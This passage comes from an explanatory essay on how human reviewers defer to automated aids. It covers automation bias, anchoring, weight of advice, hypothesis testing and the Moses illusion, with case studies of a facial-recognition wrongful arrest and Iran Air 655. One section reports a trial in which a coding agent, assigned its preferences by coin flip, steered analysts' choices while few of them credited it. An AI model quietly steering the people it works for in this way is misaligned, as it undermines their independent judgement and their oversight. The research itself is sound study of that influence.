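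The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a disease affects 15% of patients, a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 60%, and the AI puts it at 30%. If the AI's estimate were independent, it should raise hers, because 30% is twice the usual rate. But if the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow, it should probably lower hers. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that in 22.5% of assessments, treating the AI's estimate as independent would move a radiologist in the wrong direction. According to their model, giving the AI too little weight would only have reduced its benefit, whereas treating its estimate as independent can make a reading worse. In the experiment, the AI's estimates helped when it was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when it was uncertain, and the two effects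 roughly cancelled out.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people underweight AI recommendations. But the radiologists would have been wrong to ignore their own knowledge, because they were more accurate when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's estimate with their own information properly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its estimate. For one lung condition, with a radiologist's time at $10 a patient, they calculated that the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If it costs far more, people should take part in about half of the cases.

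Dermatologists resisted advice even more strongly in an experiment reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, 2025). Each of 223 dermatologists judged whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant, then saw a suggestion presented as coming from an AI and could revise their answer. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, and its suggestions were correct for 19 of the 24 lesions. When a correct suggestion contradicted a wrong first answer, the dermatologists switched to the correct answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When a wrong suggestion contradicted a correct first answer, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%).

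The dermatologists' accuracy rose by one percentage point, to 65%. It would have reached 79% if they had followed every suggestion. The scoring may exaggerate their reluctance to follow the suggestions. They answered on a scale from 0 to 100, and Küper counted the middle of the scale as wrong, so a dermatologist could move towards the right answer without getting credit.

These dermatologists abandoned 14% of their correct answers after a wrong suggestion, while participants in the Swedish ear study abandoned 54%. The experiments' designs may explain part of the difference, since the dermatologists saw the suggestion beside an answer they had just given and the ear study's participants did not.

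The datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed show a similar reluctance. The AI was right 77% of the time. People adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it correctly contradicted them, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it wrongly contradicted them. In every 100 decisions, the advice corrected about seven errors and caused just under three. Following it every time would have corrected 21 and caused 13, a net gain of eight instead of about four and a half.

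A reviewer can both accept too much wrong advice and reject too much correct advice. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, 21 recommendations each, ten of which were correct. The clinicians accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. They judged 66% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 48% if they had accepted everything. If they had accepted and rejected advice at the same rates with an aid that was right 95% of the time, they would have judged 82% correctly, compared with 95% if they had accepted everything.

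### The 106-experiment meta-analysis

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, or roughly 0.64 standard deviations), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

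The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed both (0.46). When the AI did better, as in the caseworker example, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (−0.54). In one set of experiments, for instance, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and people using the AI with 69%. When the task was classifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

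This supports the objection, at least for average accuracy. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results apply to the kind of review institutions use. However, the experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023. AI systems have since become much more capable, so they probably outperform people on more tasks now. Experiments also usually give the person and the AI accurate materials, so they provide little evidence about false records.

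Most of the experiments gave people little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they worked. In those conditions, people and AI together did slightly better than whichever was better alone (0.12), and in the others they did slightly worse (−0.17). Neither figure differs clearly from zero, and no experiment varied only the feedback. A benefits caseworker may get little such feedback, because she learns that a benefit was wrongly stopped only if somebody appeals.

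### When deference is a mistake

A reviewer makes a mistake in deferring to the aid if she did not use evidence that should have changed the decision, and she either had that evidence or could have obtained it with reasonable effort. Deferring is not a mistake just because the aid turned out to be wrong.

By this criterion, the students in the 1999 flight experiment made a mistake when they followed instructions that their gauges contradicted, because they could have checked the gauges at a glance. The physicians in the ear study, who had only the photographs to consult, are harder to fault. The AI's suggestions were right 86% of the time, while participants working alone were right 64% of the time. Some gave up correct diagnoses that they had good reason to keep, but as a group they would have done better to follow the AI every time.

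A change in how often reviewers override a machine does not show whether they are deferring to it by mistake. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists after a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI deserved more trust, or they may have begun to look less carefully, since the number of scans each read per month nearly doubled. Patient mortality did not change, but that is a crude measure of whether they were missing the AI's errors.

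*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it. Suppose the caseworker overrides the aid in 40 of her 230 disagreements, chosen at random. She will remove about seven errors and add 33, leaving 924 right decisions. If evidence available to her would have identified the 40 cases where the aid was wrong, she could have overridden those 40 instead and got 990 right. Telling her to override more or less often would not address that loss.

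How much a check can reasonably cost depends on the harm at stake. If a phone call costs the agency $15 in staff time and a wrongful decision would cost Novak $3,000, the call is worth making whenever it has more than a 0.5% chance of revealing an error. If the aid is wrong 5% of the time, that could justify a call before every recovery of this size, even when nothing in the file looks odd. If the caseworker has no time for those calls, the agency is at fault for not giving her that time.

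## Anchoring: how a first answer pulls later judgements

An aid's advice deserves weight to the extent that it carries information about the case, but people's estimates also move towards numbers that carry no information. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, named this effect anchoring. They observed that people often estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it. People usually adjust too little, so their answers stay too close to that value.

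In their best-known demonstration, the two psychologists spun a wheel of fortune, numbered from 0 to 100, in front of participants. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated it. The researchers had rigged the wheel to stop only at 10 or 65, according to LitCharts' study guide to Kahneman's later book, *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10, and 45 among people who saw 65. A 55-point difference on the wheel therefore moved the median estimate by 20 points, or 36% of that difference. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

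People can also anchor on a number they worked out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Someone who multiplies the first four numbers reaches 1,680 in the first case and 24 in the second, and has to guess the rest. The median guesses were 2,250 and 512, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

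Anchoring may also make long chains of reasoning look safer than they are. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which most people preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red to betting on a single draw from a bag that was half red. The seven-draw bet wins only 48% of the time. Their explanation is that people start from 90% and do not lower their estimate enough. A reviewer could make the same mistake with a recommendation that depends on seven claims all being true, each with a 90% chance of being right.

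The anchoring effect has held up well. *Judgment under Uncertainty* reported only a few experiments, but *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 effect sizes and found a large average effect (Hedges' *g* = 0.825), which stayed large after a correction for publication bias. The effect was weaker or absent when people only happened to see a number before making an estimate. Reviewers are usually at greater risk because they must compare an aid's figure with their own view of the case to accept or reject it.

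### How anchoring differs from automation bias

Unlike automation bias, anchoring can occur without automated advice. In the 1974 experiment, the number on the wheel moved people's estimates about the United Nations, even though nobody thought the two were related. A Palo Alto University summary of research on judges and juries describes similar effects on damages and prison terms, where the anchor can be any prominent number in the case, relevant or not. The Greek teachers likewise stayed too close to a harsh mark they thought a colleague had given.

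Students in the 1999 flight experiment often missed events when the aid gave no message about them. Automation bias can explain these omissions, but anchoring cannot, because the students had no number or earlier answer to start from.

When an aid displays an answer, automation bias and anchoring can both affect the review. Suppose the aid gives a claim a risk score of 85 out of 100, when a careful reviewer working alone would have given it 40. One caseworker sees the 85 and approves the recommendation without opening the file, which is automation bias. Another reads the whole file and settles on 70, which may well be anchoring. Telling caseworkers to read the file would help the first, but the second has already read it.

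In Ruth Novak's case, the caseworker would have calculated the same total even if she had never seen the aid's figure, so neither bias is needed to explain the mistake.

### Why a first number has this effect

Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation is that people stop adjusting too early. Suppose a participant thinks that any figure from 25% to 45% is plausible for the African share of United Nations membership. If she starts from 65%, she lowers the figure until she reaches 45%, the first one she finds plausible, and stops there. If she starts from 10%, she works upwards and stops at 25%. Each time she stops at the near edge of the plausible range, although her best estimate would be somewhere in the middle.

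In 1997, the psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed a different mechanism, selective accessibility. To decide whether the share could be 65%, the participant first considers what would make it true, so she thinks of Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana and many other African states. When she then gives an estimate, those countries are still fresh in her mind and the members from Europe and Asia are not. She estimates from a lopsided sample of what she knows instead of adjusting from 65%, much like someone who searches only for confirming evidence.

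People may also be using the number sensibly, as information. If a colleague asks whether a repair will cost more than $4,000, it is reasonable to infer that such repairs cost about that much. A reviewer who moves towards an aid's score may be making a similar inference.

The 1974 experiment shows that this last explanation, sensible use of information, cannot fully account for anchoring. People watched a wheel land on a seemingly random number and had no good reason to treat it as a hint, yet it still influenced their estimates. The other two explanations can account for that influence.

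To distinguish adjustment from selective accessibility, researchers need to find out what the anchor brings to mind, as Mussweiler and Strack did in experiments published in 2000. They asked some people whether the average annual temperature in Germany was above or below 20°C, and others whether it was above or below 5°C. Then they measured how quickly people recognised words flashed on a screen. People who had considered 20°C were quicker with summer words, and people who had considered 5°C were quicker with winter words. Selective accessibility predicts this difference, but step-by-step adjustment along a temperature scale does not.

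Payment offers another test, because people who try harder should keep adjusting for longer. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich reported in 2005 that payments and warnings made people adjust further from starting points they had thought of themselves, such as the freezing point of water when the question was about vodka, but not from numbers the experimenter supplied. In 2010, Joseph Simmons, Robyn LeBoeuf and Leif Nelson found that payment also helped with supplied numbers if people knew which direction to adjust, so the two mechanisms are less neatly divided than the earlier result suggested.

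Both mechanisms therefore seem real. More effort probably helps a reviewer who already knows that the aid's figure is too high. If she doesn't know that, she may use the effort to think of more reasons why the figure could be right.

### Weight of advice

Studies of advice usually measure its influence with a ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

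Suppose a caseworker first puts the risk of a claim at 40, sees the aid's score of 70 and settles on 55. She has moved 15 of the 30 points between her first estimate and the aid's score, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it.

The right weight on the advice depends on how accurate the caseworker and the aid are. If their errors are independent and neither leans high or low, the best weight is the variance of her errors divided by the sum of the two variances. With equal variances, that is 0.5. If her typical error is 20 points and the aid's is 10, the best weight is 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8, and a caseworker who gave the advice a weight of 0.5 would be using it too little. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people gave outside advice an average weight of about 0.3, and a study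 in which general practitioners gave an AI's estimates of cancer risk a weight of 0.54. These weights measure how much the advice influenced people, which could reflect bias, good sense or some of each.

The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. It can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, and researchers often clip such values to fit the range. Some instead use a normalised version, which divides the size of the person's move by the sum of that move and the remaining distance to the advice. The table applies both versions to a caseworker who starts at 40 and receives advice of 70.

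| Final estimate | What she did | Weight of advice | Normalised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Ignored the advice | 0 | 0 |
| 46 | Moved slightly towards it | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 55 | Went halfway | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 70 | Adopted it | 1 | 1 |
| 85 | Went past it | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 30 | Moved away from it | −0.33 | 0.2 |

The normalised version stays between 0 and 1, but it gives the same value to a caseworker who moved slightly towards the advice and one who moved away from it.

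Both versions require an initial estimate, which most institutions never record. Suppose the agency knows only that the aid's score was 70 and the caseworker's final estimate was 55. If she would have said 40 on her own, the weight was 0.5. If she would have said 10, it was 0.75, and if she would have said 55, the advice did not influence her. The agency cannot tell these cases apart. For the same reason, it cannot tell from a record of approvals whether its reviewers agreed with the aid independently or followed it.

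An experimenter can partly get round this by giving different numbers to randomly chosen groups and comparing their average answers, as Tversky and Kahneman did with the wheel. This shows the average pull on a group, but not the pull on a particular reviewer or in a particular case. Measuring that requires asking the reviewer for her judgement before she sees the AI's answer.

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

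Rosbach and colleagues recorded the first judgements of 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, who estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can give a false negative if the sample contains too little tumour. For direct DNA sequencing, the minimum is 25%.

Each expert judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with predictions from a working AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of them and made substantial errors on the rest. For half the images in each round, the experts worked against a ten-second countdown.

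The experts' estimates were off by an average of 12.0 percentage points with the AI and 14.4 without it. But the AI didn't help them decide which samples had enough tumour to test. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, an expert switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold. These switches corrected 29 mistakes and overturned 38 correct judgements.

Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 by all 560 aided estimates and report an automation bias rate of 7%. The rate must be higher among cases where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong, because there were fewer than 560 of them. But some of the 38 would probably have changed from right to wrong even without the AI, since people's estimates vary from one attempt to the next.

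To measure anchoring, the researchers fitted an equation that predicts each aided estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction. The expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. So when two experts started from the same estimate but one saw an AI prediction 10 points higher, that expert's aided estimate was about 4.4 points higher. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

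These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. Suppose an expert gives an estimate for an image that is far too low. A second look would tend to bring her closer to the truth even without help. An accurate AI prediction is also close to the truth, so the equation would count her own correction as the AI's influence. The experiment had no group that did both rounds without AI, which would have shown how much of the movement came from looking again. The researchers also found anchoring, though weaker, when the AI's prediction was further from the truth than the expert's first estimate. That anchoring is harder to explain by a second look.

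Experts abandoned correct judgements equally often with and without time pressure, 19 times in each condition. The resulting estimates missed the true value by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as more severe automation bias. But with only 19 widely scattered estimates in each group, the gap could easily be due to chance. The evidence that experts relied more on the AI under time pressure is stronger because it uses nearly all the estimates. On the normalised measure, average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. Some of that rise could still be noise, because hurried estimates vary more and the measure counts movement in any direction as reliance.

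### What breast-screening readers looked at

A reviewer's final estimate doesn't show how she examined the evidence, so Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years of experience. The readers interpreted 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with an AI that marked suspicious regions and gave each a score. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 cases without cancer on which it had raised false alarms.

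The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% (about ten cancers) when they worked alone to 39% (between five and six) when they had the AI. If the AI had put no mark on these images, the absence of a mark was the only earlier answer the readers could anchor on, so automation bias fits the result better than anchoring does.

Their visual search changed much less. On those same cases, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a drop of about 6%. This is consistent with the attentional account of automation bias, but it is small compared with the loss of almost half the detections. An average over the whole image also cannot show whether readers looked at the cancer itself. Some may have looked at it and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it.

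Surprisingly, readers correctly cleared 39% of the false-alarm cases when they saw the AI's wrong marks, but only 21% when they worked alone. Their fixations were also slightly shorter with the marks, at 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56. If readers had simply followed the marks, they would have cleared fewer cases.

One possible reason is that the AI displayed any region scoring 10 or more out of 100, so a reader worried about a shadow might have felt reassured by a score of 15. That would be anchoring on a low number. Another is that readers became less willing to call anything suspicious in the second round, whatever the AI displayed, which would also explain some of the missed cancers. Because every reader worked alone first and with the AI second, the experiment cannot separate the AI's effect from such a general change.

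### Reviewers often don't notice the influence

Asking reviewers whether an aid has swayed them is unreliable, because people are bad at recognising their own anchoring. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had an average of seven to nine years of experience, yet the listed prices influenced their valuations as much as they influenced undergraduates' valuations. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

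Confidence is no better as a warning sign, because the pathology experts felt more confident with the AI than without it and relied on it more for the estimates they felt most confident about.

The influence of AI agents that argue for their choices may be even harder to notice. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 data analysts, who used Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts made four choices of method, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of cost, and then recommended expanding or ending the programme. Both options were defensible for each choice of method. A separate coin flip for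 each analyst and each choice determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Those four coin flips were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

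Anchoring may account for part of this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, compares the agent to the first person in a meeting to name a figure, and notes that in 77% of the decisions the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. When an analyst already had a view and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time. But the agent gave arguments as well as an answer, so the trial cannot separate anchoring from persuasion. Unlike the people who watched Tversky and Kahneman's wheel, the analysts also did not know that the agent's preference had been decided by a coin, and they could reasonably treat it as expert advice.

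The 15% figure shows that a written justification can omit the source of a decision. An auditor who read the other analysts' explanations would have found sensible reasons for measuring yield per hectare, and no sign that the analyst would probably have chosen the other measure if the coin had landed differently. The figure does not prove that these analysts were unaware of the influence, because people who have to justify a choice naturally give reasons for it, and an argument can be good whoever thought of it first. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on an AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

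An agency also can't easily identify reviewers who resist anchors. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues examined more than 50,000 estimates and found that the available measures of a person's susceptibility are not reliable. A caseworker who does well on such a test may be swayed as easily as her colleagues in her next case.

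## Errors in a premise and errors in a conclusion

A reviewer who isn't swayed by an aid's figure can still approve a wrong recommendation if it depends on a false premise. A full review has to check both whether the conclusion follows from the premise and whether the premise is true. Ruth Novak's caseworker checked the reasoning but not the premise that both jobs were Novak's.

Checking the reasoning more carefully does not expose a false premise. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the aid is wrong on 50, including 20 whose files contain another person's wages. Suppose a caseworker could find the other 30 errors from the files alone. If she checks the reasoning perfectly, she catches only those 30, or 60% of the errors, and training her to do the same check better cannot raise that rate.

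Most review forms, files and screens contain only what a reviewer needs to check the reasoning. An approval screen typically shows the recommendation, the figures behind it, the rule and a button to approve or reject. The agency already has this information in one place, whereas evidence about the premise is often in another department or outside the agency. Experiments on review tend to have the same limit. The Greek teachers, for example, had to work out a mark from a list of correct answers, and nobody asked them whether the list was right.

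A claim can also be a conclusion at one stage and a premise at the next. A clerk concluded that the warehouse's payroll return belonged in Novak's file, the aid used the return to calculate her income, and the caseworker reviewed the result. By then the clerk's conclusion had become an inherited premise, which is a premise that a later stage of review accepts from an earlier stage without testing it.

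### Testing an idea where it should hold

Even people who set out to test an idea may choose tests that cannot expose its faults. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. To discover it, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

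A student who suspects that the numbers must increase by two might try 8, 10, 12, then 1, 3, 5, then 20, 22, 24. The answer is yes each time, because all these sets are in increasing order. To discover her mistake, she has to try a set that breaks her own rule, such as 2, 4, 7.

Only six students announced the correct rule first, after trying an average of eight sets. Another 22 began with a wrong rule, after an average of 3.7 sets. Fifteen of those 22 had tried no sets that conflicted with the reasons they had written down. Even after Wason told students that their rule was wrong, more than half of the sets they tried next still fitted it.

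Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected to calling this a bias towards confirmation. They argued that people generally use positive testing, examining cases where they expect their hypothesis to hold. Whether this can reveal a mistake depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth. The table shows this for a student who believes the numbers must increase by two.

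| True rule | Can a set that increases by two expose the mistake? | Can a set that does not increase by two expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers (Wason's rule) | No | Yes, for example 2, 4, 7 |
| Three even numbers | Yes, for example 1, 3, 5 | Yes, for example 4, 6, 2 |
| Consecutive even numbers in increasing order | Yes, for example 1, 3, 5 | No |

Positive testing is often sensible, especially when people are looking for something rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent and a rule flags 50 claims, 30 of them correctly. An auditor who investigates a flagged claim has a 40% chance of finding that the rule was wrong about it, compared with about 2% for an unflagged claim.

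Novak's caseworker, however, was in the same position as Wason's students. If Novak had hidden a job, the file should contain two jobs, her form should mention only one, and her income might well exceed the limit. The caseworker found all of this, but she would have found the same if a clerk had mixed up two women's records. She needed evidence that could distinguish the two explanations, such as the tax number on the payroll return. Thinking about concealment may also have brought supporting facts to mind, as in the selective accessibility account of anchoring.

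A variation on Wason's task suggests that it helps to have a definite alternative. Ryan Tweney and colleagues (1980) told participants that each set was either a "DAX" or a "MED". The DAX sets were those in increasing order, and the MED sets were all the others. Klayman and Ha report that this greatly improved success, although participants used even fewer negative tests than usual. Participants treated DAX and MED as separate ideas and tested each on sets they expected to fit it. A caseworker who considered the possibility that a file mixes two people's records could likewise look for signs of this, such as two home addresses.

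### The Moses illusion

People also overlook premises that contradict what they already know. In 1981, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answered "two", although they knew that the Ark was Noah's. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) tabulated two decades of experiments on this effect, called the Moses illusion. Erickson and Mattson's participants missed the false name in 52% of such questions, though the experiment used only four questions of this kind. When they judged similar sentences true or false, they missed it in 27%.

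Wording affects what people check. In French experiments published in 1988, Serge Brédart and Karin Modolo varied the emphasis within a false statement. People missed the error 9% of the time when the emphasis fell on the false term, as in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and 34% of the time when it fell elsewhere, as in "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark". A recommendation to "recover $3,000 paid while the claimant worked at the warehouse" similarly draws attention to the amount rather than to whether it was the claimant who worked there.

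Knowledge and care give only partial protection. In a study by Lynne Reder and Axel Cleeremans (1990), people missed 34% of the errors in facts they had just memorised, compared with 40% in facts they had not just studied. In a 1997 Dutch experiment, people told to put accuracy first missed 18%, while those told to balance speed and accuracy missed 33%.

A falsehood is also harder to notice if it fits the situation. Stephen Barton and Anthony Sanford (1993) asked people where the survivors of a crash should be buried. Depending on the wording, 26% to 46% noticed the problem when the crash involved a plane, compared with 73% to 93% when it involved a bicycle. People associate plane crashes with burials, much as they associate benefits investigations with hidden jobs.

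The Moses illusion can explain why a caseworker does not think to ask whose wages are in the file, but it does not fully explain her mistake, because people in these experiments knew the right answer and she did not. According to Büttner's summary, when researchers drew attention to the false word by putting it in capitals, people caught the error more often, partly because they became more willing to call any question faulty. A reviewer who reacted this way would catch more errors but would also override more correct recommendations.

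People who miss the false term may still sense that something is wrong. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* found that their confidence drops even when they have little chance to deliberate, so a reviewer's slight unease could be worth following up.

### Evidence collected because of the premise

A reviewer who does look for support may find plenty of it in the file. How much a piece of evidence supports a premise depends on how much likelier that evidence is if the premise is true than if it is false:

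odds that P is true after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if P is true / probability if P is false)

If the evidence is equally likely either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Novak's file contains a second job, an income gap, a high risk score and a recommendation to stop her benefit. These four items seem to support each other, but the last three follow from the payroll entry for the second job whether or not Novak earned the wages, so the caseworker has only one piece of evidence.

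The aid's search also changes which files reach the caseworker. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 claimants are hiding a second job, another 20 have someone else's wages in their file, and the aid flags all 60. Only 2% of all files mix two people's records, but a third of the flagged files do. If the caseworker assumes that mix-ups are as rare in flagged files as they are overall, she will greatly underestimate the chance that a flagged file contains one.

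People add to the problem when they choose which further evidence to collect. In a 1979 experiment by Michael Doherty and colleagues, people had to work out which of two islands a pot came from. They tended to ask how common the pot's features were on the island they favoured but not on the other, so they could not tell whether those features made their favoured island more likely.

### A facial-recognition match and a line-up

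Facial-recognition software searches a database for the faces most like the one in a photograph. If the person in the photograph is not in the database, the best result is a lookalike. The case of Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, shows what can happen next. Police arrested him in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home, and the charges were later dropped. The details here are his side's allegations, taken from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in his lawsuit against the police, which the American Civil Liberties Union has published.

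Dillon's lawyers believe that the search used an officer's photographs of a computer screen, which showed the suspect's face turned away and partly in shadow. A sergeant ran the images through the software and reported a "93% match on facial features" to Dillon. Such a score measures how similar two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. Dillon recalls the investigator telling him by phone that he had compared the footage with a photograph of Dillon and was convinced.

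Another officer then showed the restaurant's manager six photographs, one of Dillon and five of people who resembled him. The manager wrote that she was 100% sure the man was Dillon. More than two months had passed, and she had been busy working during the incident. The police never showed the photographs to the child.

The investigator and the manager may both have been right that Dillon looked like the suspect. But the software had selected him for that likeness, so their agreement added little evidence that he was guilty. Suppose a suspect has a 20% chance of being guilty before a line-up, and a witness would pick the real culprit 80% of the time. If police found the suspect through phone records, she might pick him only 10% of the time if he were innocent, so her choice would raise the probability of guilt to 67%. If software found him in a database of millions because he looked like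 the culprit, she might pick him 60% of the time even if he were innocent, and her choice would raise the probability only to 25%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a line-up identification is weaker evidence when police found the suspect by his likeness.

According to the warrant application, the manager had picked the same man as the software, so two independent sources seemed to have identified him. An arrest was a reasonable conclusion from that premise. The judge could not easily test the premise because the application omitted how little the manager had seen and the fact that the suspect was a "regular customer" at a restaurant 300 miles from Dillon's home.

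The investigator's part in the case fits the two-question analysis less well. He did look for evidence about the premise by requesting records from licence-plate readers, which had not detected either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the incident. That is weak evidence, since a suspect can travel in another car, but the investigator also knew where Dillon lived and what the manager had said about a regular customer. Dillon says he also told the investigator about the prominent scar on his face. If the allegations are correct, the investigator had the evidence he needed and disregarded it. Dillon's lawyers blame automation bias, which could explain why the investigator trusted the match. It does not readily explain the manager's choice, because nothing in the complaint indicates that she knew the match score.

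The lawyers count 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after false facial-recognition matches. In more than half, a witness picked the wrongly matched person from a set of photographs. The count includes only known mistakes, so it can't be used to work out how often line-ups go wrong. Detroit and Indiana now prohibit arrests based solely on a match followed by a photo line-up. Fingerprint searches can create the same problem, as in the FBI's mistaken identification of Brandon Mayfield.

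Police forces usually reply that a match is only a lead. After another man, Jalil Richardson, spent weeks in jail, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office described the software as "just one tool in a large toolbox", according to Common Dreams, a news site. Prosecutors dropped that case after Richardson produced time sheets showing he was at work in North Carolina. The Jacksonville Beach police have a written policy that officers must determine identity themselves, but it lists no steps for doing so, and an officer who only compared the two faces again could believe he had complied.

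Choosing reviewers who are better at recognising faces might not solve this. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake* (2026) describes a study in which people with this skill judged similarity much as the algorithms did. They could therefore find the same lookalikes convincing, though the article does not report a test of this.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Its crew, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, believed the plane was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The ship's computer had recorded the plane climbing steadily and transmitting a transponder code from the range that civilian aircraft use, according to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*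 (1988).

The belief that the plane was an F-14 probably began with a transponder reading taken from the wrong area. The plane had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. The identification officer selected the plane on his console, but the transponder reader did not follow it automatically. For almost 90 seconds the reader remained set to the area around the airfield, where it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The officer reported a code associated with Iranian F-14s. He had also checked a timetable of commercial flights, but the airliner had left 27 minutes late.

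A crew member then labelled the plane "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain. That screen could not display altitude, so an officer had to look at a smaller readout to see that the plane was climbing. The crew also sent warnings addressed to an "Iranian fighter" on a military frequency and to an "unidentified aircraft" on the civilian distress frequency. They treated the lack of reply as a sign of hostility, but it was weak evidence that the plane was a fighter. An airline pilot would not have answered to "Iranian fighter", and the inquiry thought he was probably too busy to monitor the distress frequency.

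One officer questioned the identification. He jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. Shortly before the captain fired, the officer relaying information about the plane began to report that it was losing altitude. Drawing on advice from navy medical staff, the inquiry believed that this officer had distorted the data in "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario", which it called "scenario fulfillment". The inquiry also considered simpler explanations, such as that he read out distances and others took them for altitudes, and one incident is not enough to establish which explanation is correct.

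Automation bias does not fit this case well, because the computer's altitude data were right and the officers relied instead on one another's spoken reports. The false account also spread beyond the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* noted that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first told the public that the plane was diving outside its air corridor. The inquiry found that the plane had been climbing inside the corridor.

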